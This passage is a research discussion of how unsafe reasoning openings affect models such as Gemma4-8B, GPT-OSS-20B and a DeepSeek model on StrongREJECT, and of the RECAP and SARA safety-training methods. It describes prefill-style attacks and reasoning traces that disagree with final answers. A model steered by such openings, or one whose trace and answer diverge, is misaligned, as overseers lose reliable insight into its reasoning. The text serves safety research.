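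Unsafe openings on StrongREJECT reduced the share of Gemma4-8B's traces that recognized the harm and acted on it from 89.1% to 52.1%, but reduced its share of safe answers only from 99.4% to 97.4%. Trace and answer disagreed in 37.4% of cases, up from 5.8%. GPT-OSS-20B changed very little, with disagreement rising from 0% to 1.6%. In the 14B DeepSeek model, disagreement was about 26% with or without an opening. Someone who scored only Gemma's answers would conclude that the openings had almost no effect, although they changed the reasoning in more than a third of the traces.

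Zhou and colleagues attribute the disagreement to training that rewards only answers, and argue that RECAP leaves it largely unaddressed. As evidence for this cause, they report that the models' activations separate harmful from harmless requests more sharply at the start of the answer than at the start of the trace. But the sharper separation could come from the trace itself, which the model has processed by the time it answers and which usually differs between the two kinds of request. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same pattern with almost no disagreement, so the pattern alone doesn't produce disagreement.

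Peng and colleagues' count of reconsiderations suggests that RECAP changes the reasoning, even though it never rewards the reasoning directly. Their test with a complete unsafe trace shows that the trained models also refuse without any safe reasoning. Zhou and colleagues' method, SARA, keeps the misleading openings in half of the training data but also rewards traces that recognize the harm. They report that it reduces disagreement both with and without unsafe openings.
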